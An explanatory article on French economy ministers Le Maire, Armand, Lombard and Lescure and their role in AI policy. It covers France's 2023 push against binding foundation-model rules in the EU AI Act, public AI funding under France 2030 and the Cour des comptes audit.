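# French economy ministers and AI: Le Maire, Armand, Lombard and Lescure

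## The four ministers and their powers over AI

France's minister of the economy and finance is among the most senior members of the government. The ministry, known as Bercy after its site in Paris, handles matters ranging from the public debt to industrial policy. It has also handled much of the country's policy on artificial intelligence since 2018, when France began its first national AI strategy. The minister has always shared responsibility for AI with the president, who announces the big programmes, the prime minister, who approves the large sums, and a junior minister, who usually does the daily work on AI and digital affairs.

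Four men have held the post since Emmanuel Macron became president in May 2017.

| Minister | In office | Full title | Junior minister for digital affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Le Maire | 17 May 2017 – 21 September 2024 | Economy, soon economy and finance; from July 2020 economy, finance and recovery; from May 2022 economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty | Cédric O (2019–22), Jean-Noël Barrot (2022–24), Marina Ferrari (2024) |
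| Antoine Armand | 21 September – 23 December 2024 | Economy, finance and industry | None at Bercy; Clara Chappaz worked under the higher education minister |
| Éric Lombard | 23 December 2024 – 5 October 2025 | Economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty | Clara Chappaz |
| Roland Lescure | Since 5 October 2025 | From 12 October 2025: economy, finance and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty | Anne Le Hénanff |

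Le Maire, a former diplomat who had been agriculture minister from 2009 to 2012, stayed for more than seven years, so most of the ministry's work on AI began under him. Armand served for three months, the last weeks of them in a caretaker role after parliament had voted the government down. He was a 33-year-old deputy and former finance inspector who had just become chair of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee. Lombard came from banking and insurance and had run the Caisse des dépôts since December 2017. The Caisse is a public financial institution that owns Bpifrance jointly with the state. Bpifrance is the public investment bank that handles much of the state's money for companies.

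Lescure is an economist by training. According to *Roland Lescure*, from the ESM, the eurozone's rescue fund, he held posts at the ministry and the national statistics institute in the 1990s, moved into asset management, and was chief investment officer of Quebec's public pension investor from 2009 to 2017. He then became a deputy for Macron's party. ENSAE Paris's *Alumni* (2022) recorded his appointment on 4 July 2022 as minister delegate for industry, a junior post under Le Maire, which he held until September 2024. He was therefore at the ministry during the 2023 dispute over the EU's AI law, but Barrot was responsible for digital affairs, and Le Maire's position in 2023 was not necessarily Lescure's. Lescure was still economy minister in mid-November 2026, when Journal du Net's *Roland Lescure juge la prévision de croissance pour 2027 à risque* (2026) reported his doubts about the next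 year's growth forecast.

### "Digital sovereignty" in the title

Digital sovereignty is the aim of not depending on foreign companies or governments for essential digital technology. The term entered the economy minister's title in May 2022, when Macron formed a new government after his re-election. The French government (2022) was already using the longer title in a decree of 1 June on another minister's powers.

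The economy minister's title has lost its reference to digital sovereignty twice. The French government's *Décret du 21 septembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024) made Armand minister of "economy, finance and industry", and three months later its *Décret du 23 décembre 2024* (2024) restored the reference for Lombard. Lescure's first title, in a government that resigned after a day, covered only industrial and energy sovereignty. A week later, the *Décret du 12 octobre 2025* (2025) reappointed him and added "digital", but *Miembro del Consejo de Gobernadores*, the European Investment Bank's page for its French governor, still uses the earlier title.

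Both changes to the economy minister's title reflected the digital portfolio's move out of the economy ministry. In September 2024 Chappaz, the secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, worked under the minister for higher education and research. In the short-lived government of October 2025, the civil service minister, Naïma Moutchou, was responsible for AI. Since 2022, the title has therefore been a fair guide to whether the economy minister has any formal responsibility for AI.

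It is much less clear what the phrase commits a minister to. Thomas Courbe (2026), in *Maitriser le numerique pour rester souverains*, described it as reducing dependence by mastering critical technologies, using AI more widely and favouring European suppliers. Courbe heads Bercy's enterprise directorate, so this is close to an official definition. The aim is broad enough to justify a subsidy to a French company, a rule that public bodies buy European software, or lighter regulation for a European developer, and people who share it can disagree about all of these measures.

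### The junior minister

The junior minister is responsible for much of what a newspaper might call "Bercy's AI policy". The post has changed rank and parent ministry several times. Cédric O and Ferrari were secretaries of state, the lowest rank in a French government, while Barrot was a minister delegate. AI first appeared in the job title in September 2024, when Chappaz took the post.

In October 2024 the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe objected to Chappaz's first placement in *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. He asked how a secretary of state under the higher education minister could handle cybersecurity law, online harassment and several European regulations at once. He added that many experts had already disliked the attachment to Bercy, because digital affairs are more than an economic matter, and had wanted a full ministry. The government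 answered in March 2025, after Chappaz had moved to Bercy as minister delegate. It said her job was to steer the policies meant to develop and spread AI in France, in line with the national strategy and European rules, including the AI Act, and mentioned Lombard only as the minister to whom she was attached.

Le Hénanff has the same portfolio under Lescure and often speaks in his place. According to the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, she presented the government's plans for AI and digital affairs to deputies in January 2026. When a deputy later asked what France would make of the G7 digital meeting it had chaired, she answered there instead of Lescure.

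The senior minister still has influence over AI policy. The enterprise directorate answers to him, he can take over any issue he cares about, and journalists quote him more. He also has one legal power over AI companies. A foreign investor needs his authorisation to take control of a French firm in a sensitive field, and the official list of critical technologies includes AI. How much more he does depends on his interest and how much time the budget leaves him. His control over the budget has also varied. In Armand's government the budget minister worked under the prime minister, Lombard had a minister for public accounts under him, and Lescure serves alongside a separate minister for public accounts.

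### Who decides on the money

France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that Macron announced in October 2021, pays for much of the national AI strategy. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, gives the most detailed account of how a project gets its money and who does what.

A national AI coordinator, with a staff of little more than one deputy, works in the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (Direction générale des entreprises, or DGE) and chairs the committees that run the AI strategy. One of these committees prepares the administration's positions for a monthly meeting that governs France 2030's digital spending across ministries. If that meeting approves a project, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the prime minister that runs France 2030, signs the formal investment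 decision. Anything above €15 million also needs the agreement of France 2030's executive committee, made up of the heads of the directorates concerned, and then the prime minister's approval, which takes several months.

An operator then distributes the money. For research, this is usually the national research agency (ANR), which runs the call for projects, convenes an international jury, proposes a list of winners to the prime minister, signs the contracts and makes the payments. Bpifrance follows similar steps for its own programmes, but without outside experts or juries.

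Bpifrance is harder to classify than the ANR because it also does business of its own. Its representative told the Assemblée nationale that it is both a bank and an investment fund, and mentioned 630 advisory missions on AI for French firms. When Bpifrance puts money into an AI company, it may be spending France 2030 funds on the state's behalf or investing as any fund would, and readers cannot tell which from a minister's congratulations on the day.

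Timing also makes it harder to give a minister credit or blame. The largest item in the strategy's second phase was a group of nine university centres called IA Clusters. The government announced the scheme in November 2021, when Le Maire was economy minister, and committed the first money in November 2024, in the middle of Armand's three months in office. It would be odd to call the scheme Armand's policy, and it was not obviously Le Maire's either, because the ANR ran the competition, the computer science institute Inria steered the programme, and directorates of the higher education ministry monitored it. Research and higher education received about two thirds of the phase's budget.

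The Cour blamed these long delays partly on the complexity of France 2030 and partly on the habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. An announcement there may be the third of the same funding. The Cour's report is not quite consistent about who announced the strategy's third phase in February 2025. Its summary says the president did so at the Paris AI summit, while a later chapter traces the announcement to a meeting of the interministerial committee on AI a few days earlier. Both accounts are probably broadly true, but neither gives the economy minister the main role.

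The Cour thought the arrangement too weak for what AI had become. It recommended replacing the coordinator with a general secretariat for AI, directly under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the agencies. This would move coordination from Bercy back to the prime minister. The first coordinator worked in one of the prime minister's services in 2018 and 2019, and the job moved to the DGE in March 2020.

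### Who speaks for France in Brussels

The other large AI decision of these years was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Constance Le Grip (2023), in *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, explained the risk levels to fellow deputies during the negotiations. The highest level covers practices that the law forbids, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The next covers high-risk systems, such as surgical robots and those used in critical infrastructure, education or border control, whose makers must meet a set of obligations. Most AI, including spam filters and video games, falls into the limited-risk or low-risk category.

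Foundation models fit badly into this design. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. The final law calls these general-purpose AI models. The same model might be used to mark exams, which is high-risk, and to write dialogue for a game, which is not. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for the companies that built such models. In 2023, the main French concern became whether there should be any, and how strict they should be.

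EU institutions settle questions like this in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency, which was Spain's in late 2023, negotiates for all of them. France therefore had to work through the Council, where its diplomats defend one national position. The Secrétariat général des affaires européennes, an office under the prime minister, settles that position among the ministries. The economy ministry's view carries a good deal of weight on a law about technology companies, but it can be overruled or changed, and outsiders rarely see which.

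Governments also try to influence one another with non-papers, which are informal, unsigned documents that state a position without binding anyone to it. France, Germany and Italy circulated one about foundation models in November 2023. It is good evidence of what the three governments were prepared to say together, but poor evidence of what any one minister wanted, because it is unsigned and the text is already a compromise.

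Le Grip noted that Le Maire, whose title included digital sovereignty, and Barrot, who had the digital portfolio, both represented France at the British AI safety summit at the start of that same month. A statement attributed to "France" could have come from either of them or from the president's office. Le Maire's many interviews and speeches are a much more reliable source for his own views.

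## Le Maire and the 2023 dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

By October 2023 the negotiators in Brussels were moving towards binding rules for foundation models. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how they reached that point. In late 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the member states proposed leaving the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament wanted to settle them in the law, and in June 2023 it adopted a draft with a new article, 28b. Developers of foundation models would have to show the authorities what foreseeable risks their models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in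 training.

In October the negotiators considered adding a top tier for "very capable" models, whose developers would face regular outside vetting, independent audits and a duty to reduce risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier. Corporate Europe Observatory named five, all American.

French ministers already disliked the direction of the talks. Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, called the Parliament's position "excessive" and feared that it would keep European companies from building anything like ChatGPT (AI Business, *France*). Le Maire spoke more generally at a Bpifrance conference on 5 October, saying that France and Europe had to create their own generative AI and think first about "innovating, investing and developing" instead of regulating and controlling (Bloomberg Law, *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased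 Tech Innovation Investment*, 2023).

### Rome and Bletchley Park

On 30 October Le Maire met Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, and Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister for enterprises, in Rome, with industry representatives. Their joint statement, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published as *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industrial policy: simpler procedures for projects involving several countries, more venture capital, and a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models. On the AI Act, the ministers committed to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" with fewer burdens on companies.

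Among the ministers' quoted remarks, only Habeck's mention general-purpose AI. He said that he and his two colleagues agreed it needed innovation-friendly regulation, and that rules should apply where specific risks arise in use. Le Maire spoke of research, computing power, entrepreneurs and joint investment, and added that the coming European law would mitigate the risks. This difference may mean little, since ministers' offices usually write such quotations and Le Maire put his name to the whole statement. But the Rome text does not show him leading a campaign against rules for foundation models.

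Three days later Le Maire was at the British AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* has the fullest account of his remarks to reporters. He said nobody really knew the long-term risks, so companies and states had to work together on "the first pillars" of regulation. He also said innovation must come before regulation, and the rules should allow a "European OpenAI" to emerge.

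Le Maire was asked how seriously to take the summit declaration's commitments on human rights, given the records of some governments that had signed it. He answered that this was "not the right place" to argue about the situation in each country. He defended the invitation to China, saying that leaving it out would be a mistake if the aim was to be efficient.

Le Maire's sharpest remarks were about market power. He told reporters that Nvidia had 92% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train AI, and that its dominance was creating "growing inequalities" between countries and stifling competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Says Nvidia's AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023). He wanted the AI Act to leave room for a European competitor. Corporate Europe Observatory was just as worried about a handful of American companies controlling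 AI, but it wanted strict rules on foundation models because those companies made most of them.

### The joint non-paper

The Spanish presidency had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models and, as Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wanted to end the exemptions for open-source models. France and Germany objected that the rules should be based on the risk of an AI system in use, not on the underlying model. On Friday 10 November they asked for the planned approach to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at perhaps 0% or 10%, though by the following Wednesday his estimate was back to 50%.

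On 17 November, Macron told a start-up event in Paris by video message that the law should regulate uses, not the technologies themselves, and that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive", according to the Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The next day the three governments circulated their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*.

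The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, explaining how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments' examples of what to include were the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only the card would be compulsory. Codes of conduct would cover the rest, perhaps following principles the G7 had agreed.

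An AI governance body would help to write guidelines and could check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected breaches public. There would be no sanctions at first. A system of sanctions "could" follow after an observation period, whose length the governments left open, if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency commitments and failed to correct the problem. An analysis of the failures and an impact assessment would have to come first.

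The governments also opposed a two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. One reason, reported by Reuters in *EU AI Act*, was that customers might trust smaller European providers less if the code bound only the large, mainly American ones. This argument is slightly odd, because a small company could have followed the stricter rules voluntarily. In principle, tiers also favored start-ups, since the heaviest duties would have fallen on their biggest competitors. The objection makes more sense if Paris and Berlin expected their own companies to reach the top tier before long.

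### The December deal

The Parliament's negotiators offered to accept a code of conduct for foundation models, but only alongside binding duties. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* that they wanted all developers to supply technical information, and developers of models with systemic risks to meet binding requirements on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. On 27 November the Spanish presidency still said it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The Commission meanwhile drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model" and required the makers of powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring.

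Barrot warned on 5 December that even a deal might leave details for another round of talks, according to Reuters' *More talks required on AI rules even if there is a deal* (2023). Negotiators settled the main terms for general-purpose models by early 7 December, as the IAPP reported in *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, and spent much of the remaining time on police use of AI. They announced the full agreement late on 8 December.

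The Act as adopted sets two levels of obligations for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can still use codes of practice to show that they comply.

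| | Tiered plan, autumn 2023 | Joint non-paper | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with a stricter tier for the most capable | All foundation models, without tiers | All general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for systemic risk |
| Main duties | Risk and copyright duties; audits and risk reduction in the top tier | A model card for each model | Documentation and a training-data summary; testing and incident reports in the top tier |
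| Legal force | Binding law | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding law, with fines |

France lost on the main point, since the Act itself sets tiered rules for foundation models. Its remaining objection was largely to where the line between the tiers was drawn. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from.

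A hypothetical start-up that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the stricter duties would apply even if customers used the model for the same things. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted one system in the world above the threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4. The French complaint was about the future, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as they train larger models.

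### France's last objections

On 11 December, three days after the deal, Macron criticised it at an event in Toulouse. According to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023), he said "I think it's not a good idea" and warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Before the winter break, France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the agreement, saying they had not seen the final text, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*.

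Bertuzzi (2024), writing for the news site Euractiv, gives the most detailed account of the following weeks. French officials tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency from Spain, asked the member states to accept or reject the text as it stood. Germany decided at the end of January to support it, and Italy did not want a fight while chairing the G7. The French government was itself divided. Le Maire's ministry criticised the text, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

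On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Foo reported for Reuters that France was "the last holdout" and had secured strict conditions. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quoted the French economy ministry as saying that France had agreed "because we have been heard". According to Agence Europe, France had obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, an explanatory paragraph before a law's articles.

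*Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), by the digital policy group Open Future, says more bluntly that France backed down on both of its remaining points, the threshold, which it thought too low, and copyright transparency, which it thought too broad. This account is closer to the legal text, because most of what France cited as a gain was in a declaration that the Commission made on the day of the vote. The declaration promised a template for the training-data summary and updates to the parameters for classifying models. France was still "reiterating" its support for it in its formal statement at the adoption in May, published with the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In January 2025 France asked again for a new threshold, this time by August, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models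 with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.

### How much of the push was Le Maire's

Le Maire's economy ministry clearly wanted lighter rules, but there is much less evidence that he devised the French position or directed the campaign. The non-paper is unsigned and names no ministry. His recorded remarks on the subject predate the breakdown of the talks, and none deals with model cards, tiers or thresholds. In press reports from the weeks between Bletchley and the deal, the named defenders of the French position are Macron and Barrot.

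In June 2023, Barrot told parliament, in reply to a question from the deputy Portarrieu (2023), that he, the prime minister and the economy minister were all working to balance protecting citizens with encouraging innovation. The evidence is consistent with Macron setting the position, Barrot explaining it and Le Maire agreeing with it, while Bercy's officials did much of the work, though Le Maire may have done more in private.

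Le Maire gave his own reasons on 15 February 2024, two weeks after the vote, in a speech at the opening of Google's AI centre in Paris, with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, beside him. He said Europeans had a habit of regulating before innovating, and argued that people who begin by regulating an innovation generally do so because they have not mastered it. He wanted to "innover avant de réguler" (innovate before regulating) and then put up "all the barriers that are necessary" (*Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub*, 2024).

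He spent most of the speech explaining why he thought France could succeed. He cited its excellent scientists, its cluster of researchers and companies, firms such as Mistral, and nuclear power for data centres. He said that France, like the rest of Europe, lacked money. AI required tens of billions of euros, which he said banks could not supply, so Europe urgently needed a single capital market. He did not mention the AI Act, whose text France had just approved.

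The slogan leaves out that Europeans were already using foundation models, most of them American. Waiting to regulate until Europe had its own models would have meant no specific rules for those already in use. The three governments pointed out in the non-paper that laws on data protection and online platforms already applied, but Le Maire did not make that argument in the speech.

### Whether to regulate models or their uses

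France argued that the law should apply to the use of a model, because a model is harmless until someone does something with it. It also objected to the cost of compliance. In an open letter, 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and of a widening productivity gap with the United States. A start-up with 20 employees cannot afford the department of compliance lawyers that a large American company can.

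These two arguments are hard to reconcile. Regulating only uses puts the duties on companies that build products from someone else's model, and many of these are small too. A hospital supplier that adapts a large model cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in it. Bertuzzi reported that the Parliament was united in refusing to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the whole burden to smaller companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft and OpenAI had also lobbied for rules on applications instead of technology, which suggests that the approach suited large developers at least as well as Mistral.

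Voss, a conservative MEP wary of heavy regulation, argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what the Parliament was asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). The non-paper tends to support Voss, since a compulsory model card with results on bias and security is itself a rule about the model. The governments had accepted that developers should have some duties, and the disagreement was over how many and who would enforce them.

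A group of researchers warned in Le Monde (2023) that foundation models could produce false information and take unwanted actions, leading to a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, urged the French, German and Italian governments not to accept the industry's claim that regulation would stifle innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later judged that France "almost sank" the Act.

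The argument about cost is the more persuasive of the two, although the companies' letter is a forecast by firms with a stake in the outcome. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said after the deal that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for his company.

### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral was a few months old when the dispute began. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Mistral's representatives had met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company's creation, and that Macron had invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next. If he was right, the companies' most useful contact was the president rather than the economy minister.

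Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, Le Maire's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. He helped launch the open letter from the 150 companies and wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect ban European ones. He and Mensch also sat on the committee on generative AI that advised the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne.

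O was accused of a conflict of interest because of this combination of roles. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority for public officials had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. French senators criticised him, and Max Tegmark, president of the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, told him that former officeholders should stay out of politics connected with their old portfolio. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no finding that O broke the restrictions.

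It also accused him of changing sides. As secretary of state in 2022, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's framework then differed from the American one. O responded to this under oath on 13 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he says that his positions have not changed "one iota". He had supported the original AI Act, which regulated uses, and still wanted strict rules for AI aimed at children, even though his new company sells to parents. He opposed regulating "the power of the technology" regardless of whether a model was used to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He said that no one regulates hammers, but hitting someone with one is illegal. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide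 where to strike.

The distinction is coherent, since a minister could have wanted more regulation in 2022 and still objected to this kind. O's chronology is weaker, because he told the inquiry that the disputed rules had appeared in September 2023, but the Parliament had already adopted its article on foundation models in June. He also said that developers above the computing threshold must ask for authorisation, when the Act only requires them to notify the Commission. He conceded that the threshold was no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but said the burden fell on smaller companies that were just starting.

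## Public money for AI: France 2030 and state support for Mistral

When Le Maire said in February 2024 that AI required tens of billions of euros, the French state was spending far less. Between 2018 and mid-2025 it committed about €2.1 billion to its national AI strategy, and more than half of that went to research and higher education. Mistral, the success story that ministers most like to cite, raised nearly all its money from private investors.

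### How France 2030 pays for AI

Universities, laboratories and companies apply for France 2030 money through procedures that a France 2030 document on robotics and AI (2025) describes as open, demanding and selective. The ANR, Bpifrance, the Caisse des dépôts and ADEME (the agency for the ecological transition) distribute the plan's money.

Most of the money is in grants. The strategy's largest scheme provides €360 million to nine university IA Clusters, from €20 million for Rennes to €75 million for PR[AI]RIE in Paris. Each cluster had to raise at least a further 20% from private partners, and most raised much more, according to the Cour des comptes. These partners include foreign companies, such as Facebook, through Facebook France, in Paris and the Chinese company Huawei in Grenoble.

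The state also pays for computing. Researchers and companies can use Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, at low cost, or for free if they do open research. During the strategy's second phase, a €40 million extension raised its power from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second). Demand is still more than five times its capacity.

Equity comes from Bpifrance. In 2024 a government-appointed commission on AI proposed a €10 billion investment fund. The state rejected the proposal, but Bpifrance is due to invest the same amount in the sector by 2029, far more than all the strategy's budgets so far combined. The state could also support French companies by buying from them, but the Cour des comptes found that it had hardly done so.

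### The three phases

Macron launched the strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The government planned to spend €1,527 million in the first phase, up to 2022, and committed €1,272 million, meaning it promised the money to particular recipients but might pay it over several years. Research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while the budget for business shrank from €390 million to €114 million. The government dropped the €128 million set aside for university courses below doctoral level. These figures are approximate, because officials had great difficulty reconstructing the accounts for the Cour.

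The government announced the second phase in November 2021, with €1.5 billion of state money. Most of the phase began only in 2023. By then the government had cut the budget by a third, to €1,055 million, and ChatGPT had changed its priorities. The government had not planned for generative AI, so officials found €136 million for it, partly by trimming other programmes. They cut the IA Clusters' funding by a fifth and their duration from seven years to five. The government gave €10 million to help companies adopt AI, supposedly the main aim of the phase.

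At the VivaTech fair in June 2023, Macron pledged €500 million to build up world-class AI centres. The Cour's budget tables have no separate line for this pledge. The programmes first announced that month, including the Jean Zay extension, had budgets totalling about €127 million. Adding the €360 million for the clusters gives about €487 million, so much of the pledge may have been money already announced in 2021, but that is only a guess from the arithmetic.

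The third phase, announced in February 2025, has four priorities: computing, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI. Its main new scheme, "Pionniers de l'IA", has €100 million for ambitious applications in strategic industries. Another €25 million is for chips and the software that connects them to applications. The Cour also lists €170 million for cloud services and computing, already included in the state's cloud strategy, and €40 million for university posts, carried over from the second phase. Only €125 million of the €335 million total was new.

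In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised another €655 million, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). That is over twice what the state had paid out under the second phase by mid-2025. Lecornu also announced an AI chatbot for a million public employees.

| Sum | Who announced it | Public or private | Announced | Committed | Paid |
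|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2018–22 | Macron, March 2018 | Public | €1.5 billion | €1.27 billion | No reliable figure |
| Second phase | Government, November 2021 | Public | €1.5 billion, later €1.06 billion | €830 million by June 2025 | €289 million by June 2025 |
| AI centres | Macron, June 2023 | Public | €500 million | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
| "Invested since 2018" | Bayrou's government, February 2025 | Public | More than €2.5 billion | €2.1 billion by June 2025 | At most €1.56 billion by June 2025 |
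| Paris AI summit | Macron, February 2025 | Mostly private | €109 billion | No total | No total |
| Extra money for AI | Lecornu, June 2026 | Public | €655 million | No figure | No figure |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a press kit from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle with a foreword by Prime Minister François Bayrou, describes more than €2.5 billion as "invested". That is the wrong word, because the figure is the sum of two budgets, €1.5 billion for the first phase and €1 billion for the second. Even if the state had paid every euro it committed in the first phase, total payments by June 2025 would have been about €1.56 billion.

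A 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, puts the cost at €2.4 billion, which appears to combine first-phase commitments with the second-phase budget. Under a wider definition that includes work in fields such as cloud computing and electronics, France 2030 as a whole had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024.

### The €109 billion and the data centres

The €109 billion that Macron announced around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 consists mostly of what companies and foreign funds said they would invest in France, largely in data centres. The record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale the following month treats it as private investment.

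In the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national, accused Macron of begging Emiratis and Canadians for the money and of putting France in the hands of foreign states. The industry minister, Marc Ferracci, answered that the investment would create jobs and build French "sovereignty" and "independence" in AI. He mentioned the country's available land, good connections and low-carbon electricity, but did not address who would own the data centres. It helps that a data centre in France is subject to French law and uses French power, but a foreign owner still decides who may use it and on what terms.

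The state supports these projects mainly with practical help. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle offered investors 35 sites covering 1,200 hectares, a contact point at the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centres that meet environmental and other conditions. A recent law had already cut the best-case time for a permit from nine months to six. The government also wanted to remove data centres from the remit of the national commission for public debate and simplify lawsuits against them. It expected these changes to save another nine to 18 months.

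The grid can connect the 35 sites only from 2027. Another 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity was already being connected in February 2025. According to the Cour, investors had given more detail about their plans by that November. The largest project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, by a joint venture of Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral and the American chip company Nvidia. When the partners presented it in May 2025, they expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open it in 2028. On that timetable, much of the €109 billion will remain a plan for some years. France and the EU are also jointly paying for Alice Recoque, a public supercomputer many times as powerful as Jean Zay, which is due sooner, by the end of 2026.

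### The audit of November 2025

The Cour had reviewed the strategy's research programmes in April 2023. For the new report, its auditors examined some 20 public bodies and interviewed about 50 people between March and May 2025, and held hearings in September. They covered the two completed phases and the plans for the third.

The auditors thought the turn to generative AI had been a success. France had one company working on such models at the start of 2023 and soon had about ten. The number of AI start-ups had doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000, and they raised almost €2 billion in 2024. The auditors also praised the research centres, the computing programme and the work on AI that uses less energy. They cited France's rise from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index but dated it to September 2025, although the government's press kit had already reported it in February 2025.

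The strategy's contribution to this success is harder to establish. The main grant programme for generative AI was a €58 million call for "digital commons", such as open models and shared data. It made its first commitments in June 2024 and had paid out €9 million a year later. Most of the start-ups' growth came before the money. The Cour argues that the call encouraged investors, which is possible, but it gives little evidence. Its better example is the national AI coordinator, who met many founders before they had set up their companies or chosen France.

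The sharpest criticism is that the strategy did little for anyone outside AI. It was supposed to speed up the spread of AI through the economy, but according to the Cour it did not. Schools and universities were slow to adapt their courses, and from 2023 the strategy gave nothing to AI in public services. An earlier scheme to match large organisations with AI suppliers led to actual use in only about one case in ten. The government also began each new phase without evaluating the one before.

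The Cour made ten recommendations, including a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, a proper evaluation, longer-term funding for universities and less reliance on competitive calls. It thought the state could no longer pay for most of the computing that AI needs, and should instead negotiate access to private machines that it helps to finance. It also wanted public bodies to buy more from French AI companies, and takeovers to be monitored more closely.

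Progress on coordination has been poor. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the right-wing deputy Valentin (2026) said the post of national coordinator was vacant for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026. He attributed this finding to the Cour, which cannot be right, because its report came out four months before the vacancy ended. If his dates are correct, the government left the post empty during and after the audit, then filled the job that the auditors wanted to replace.

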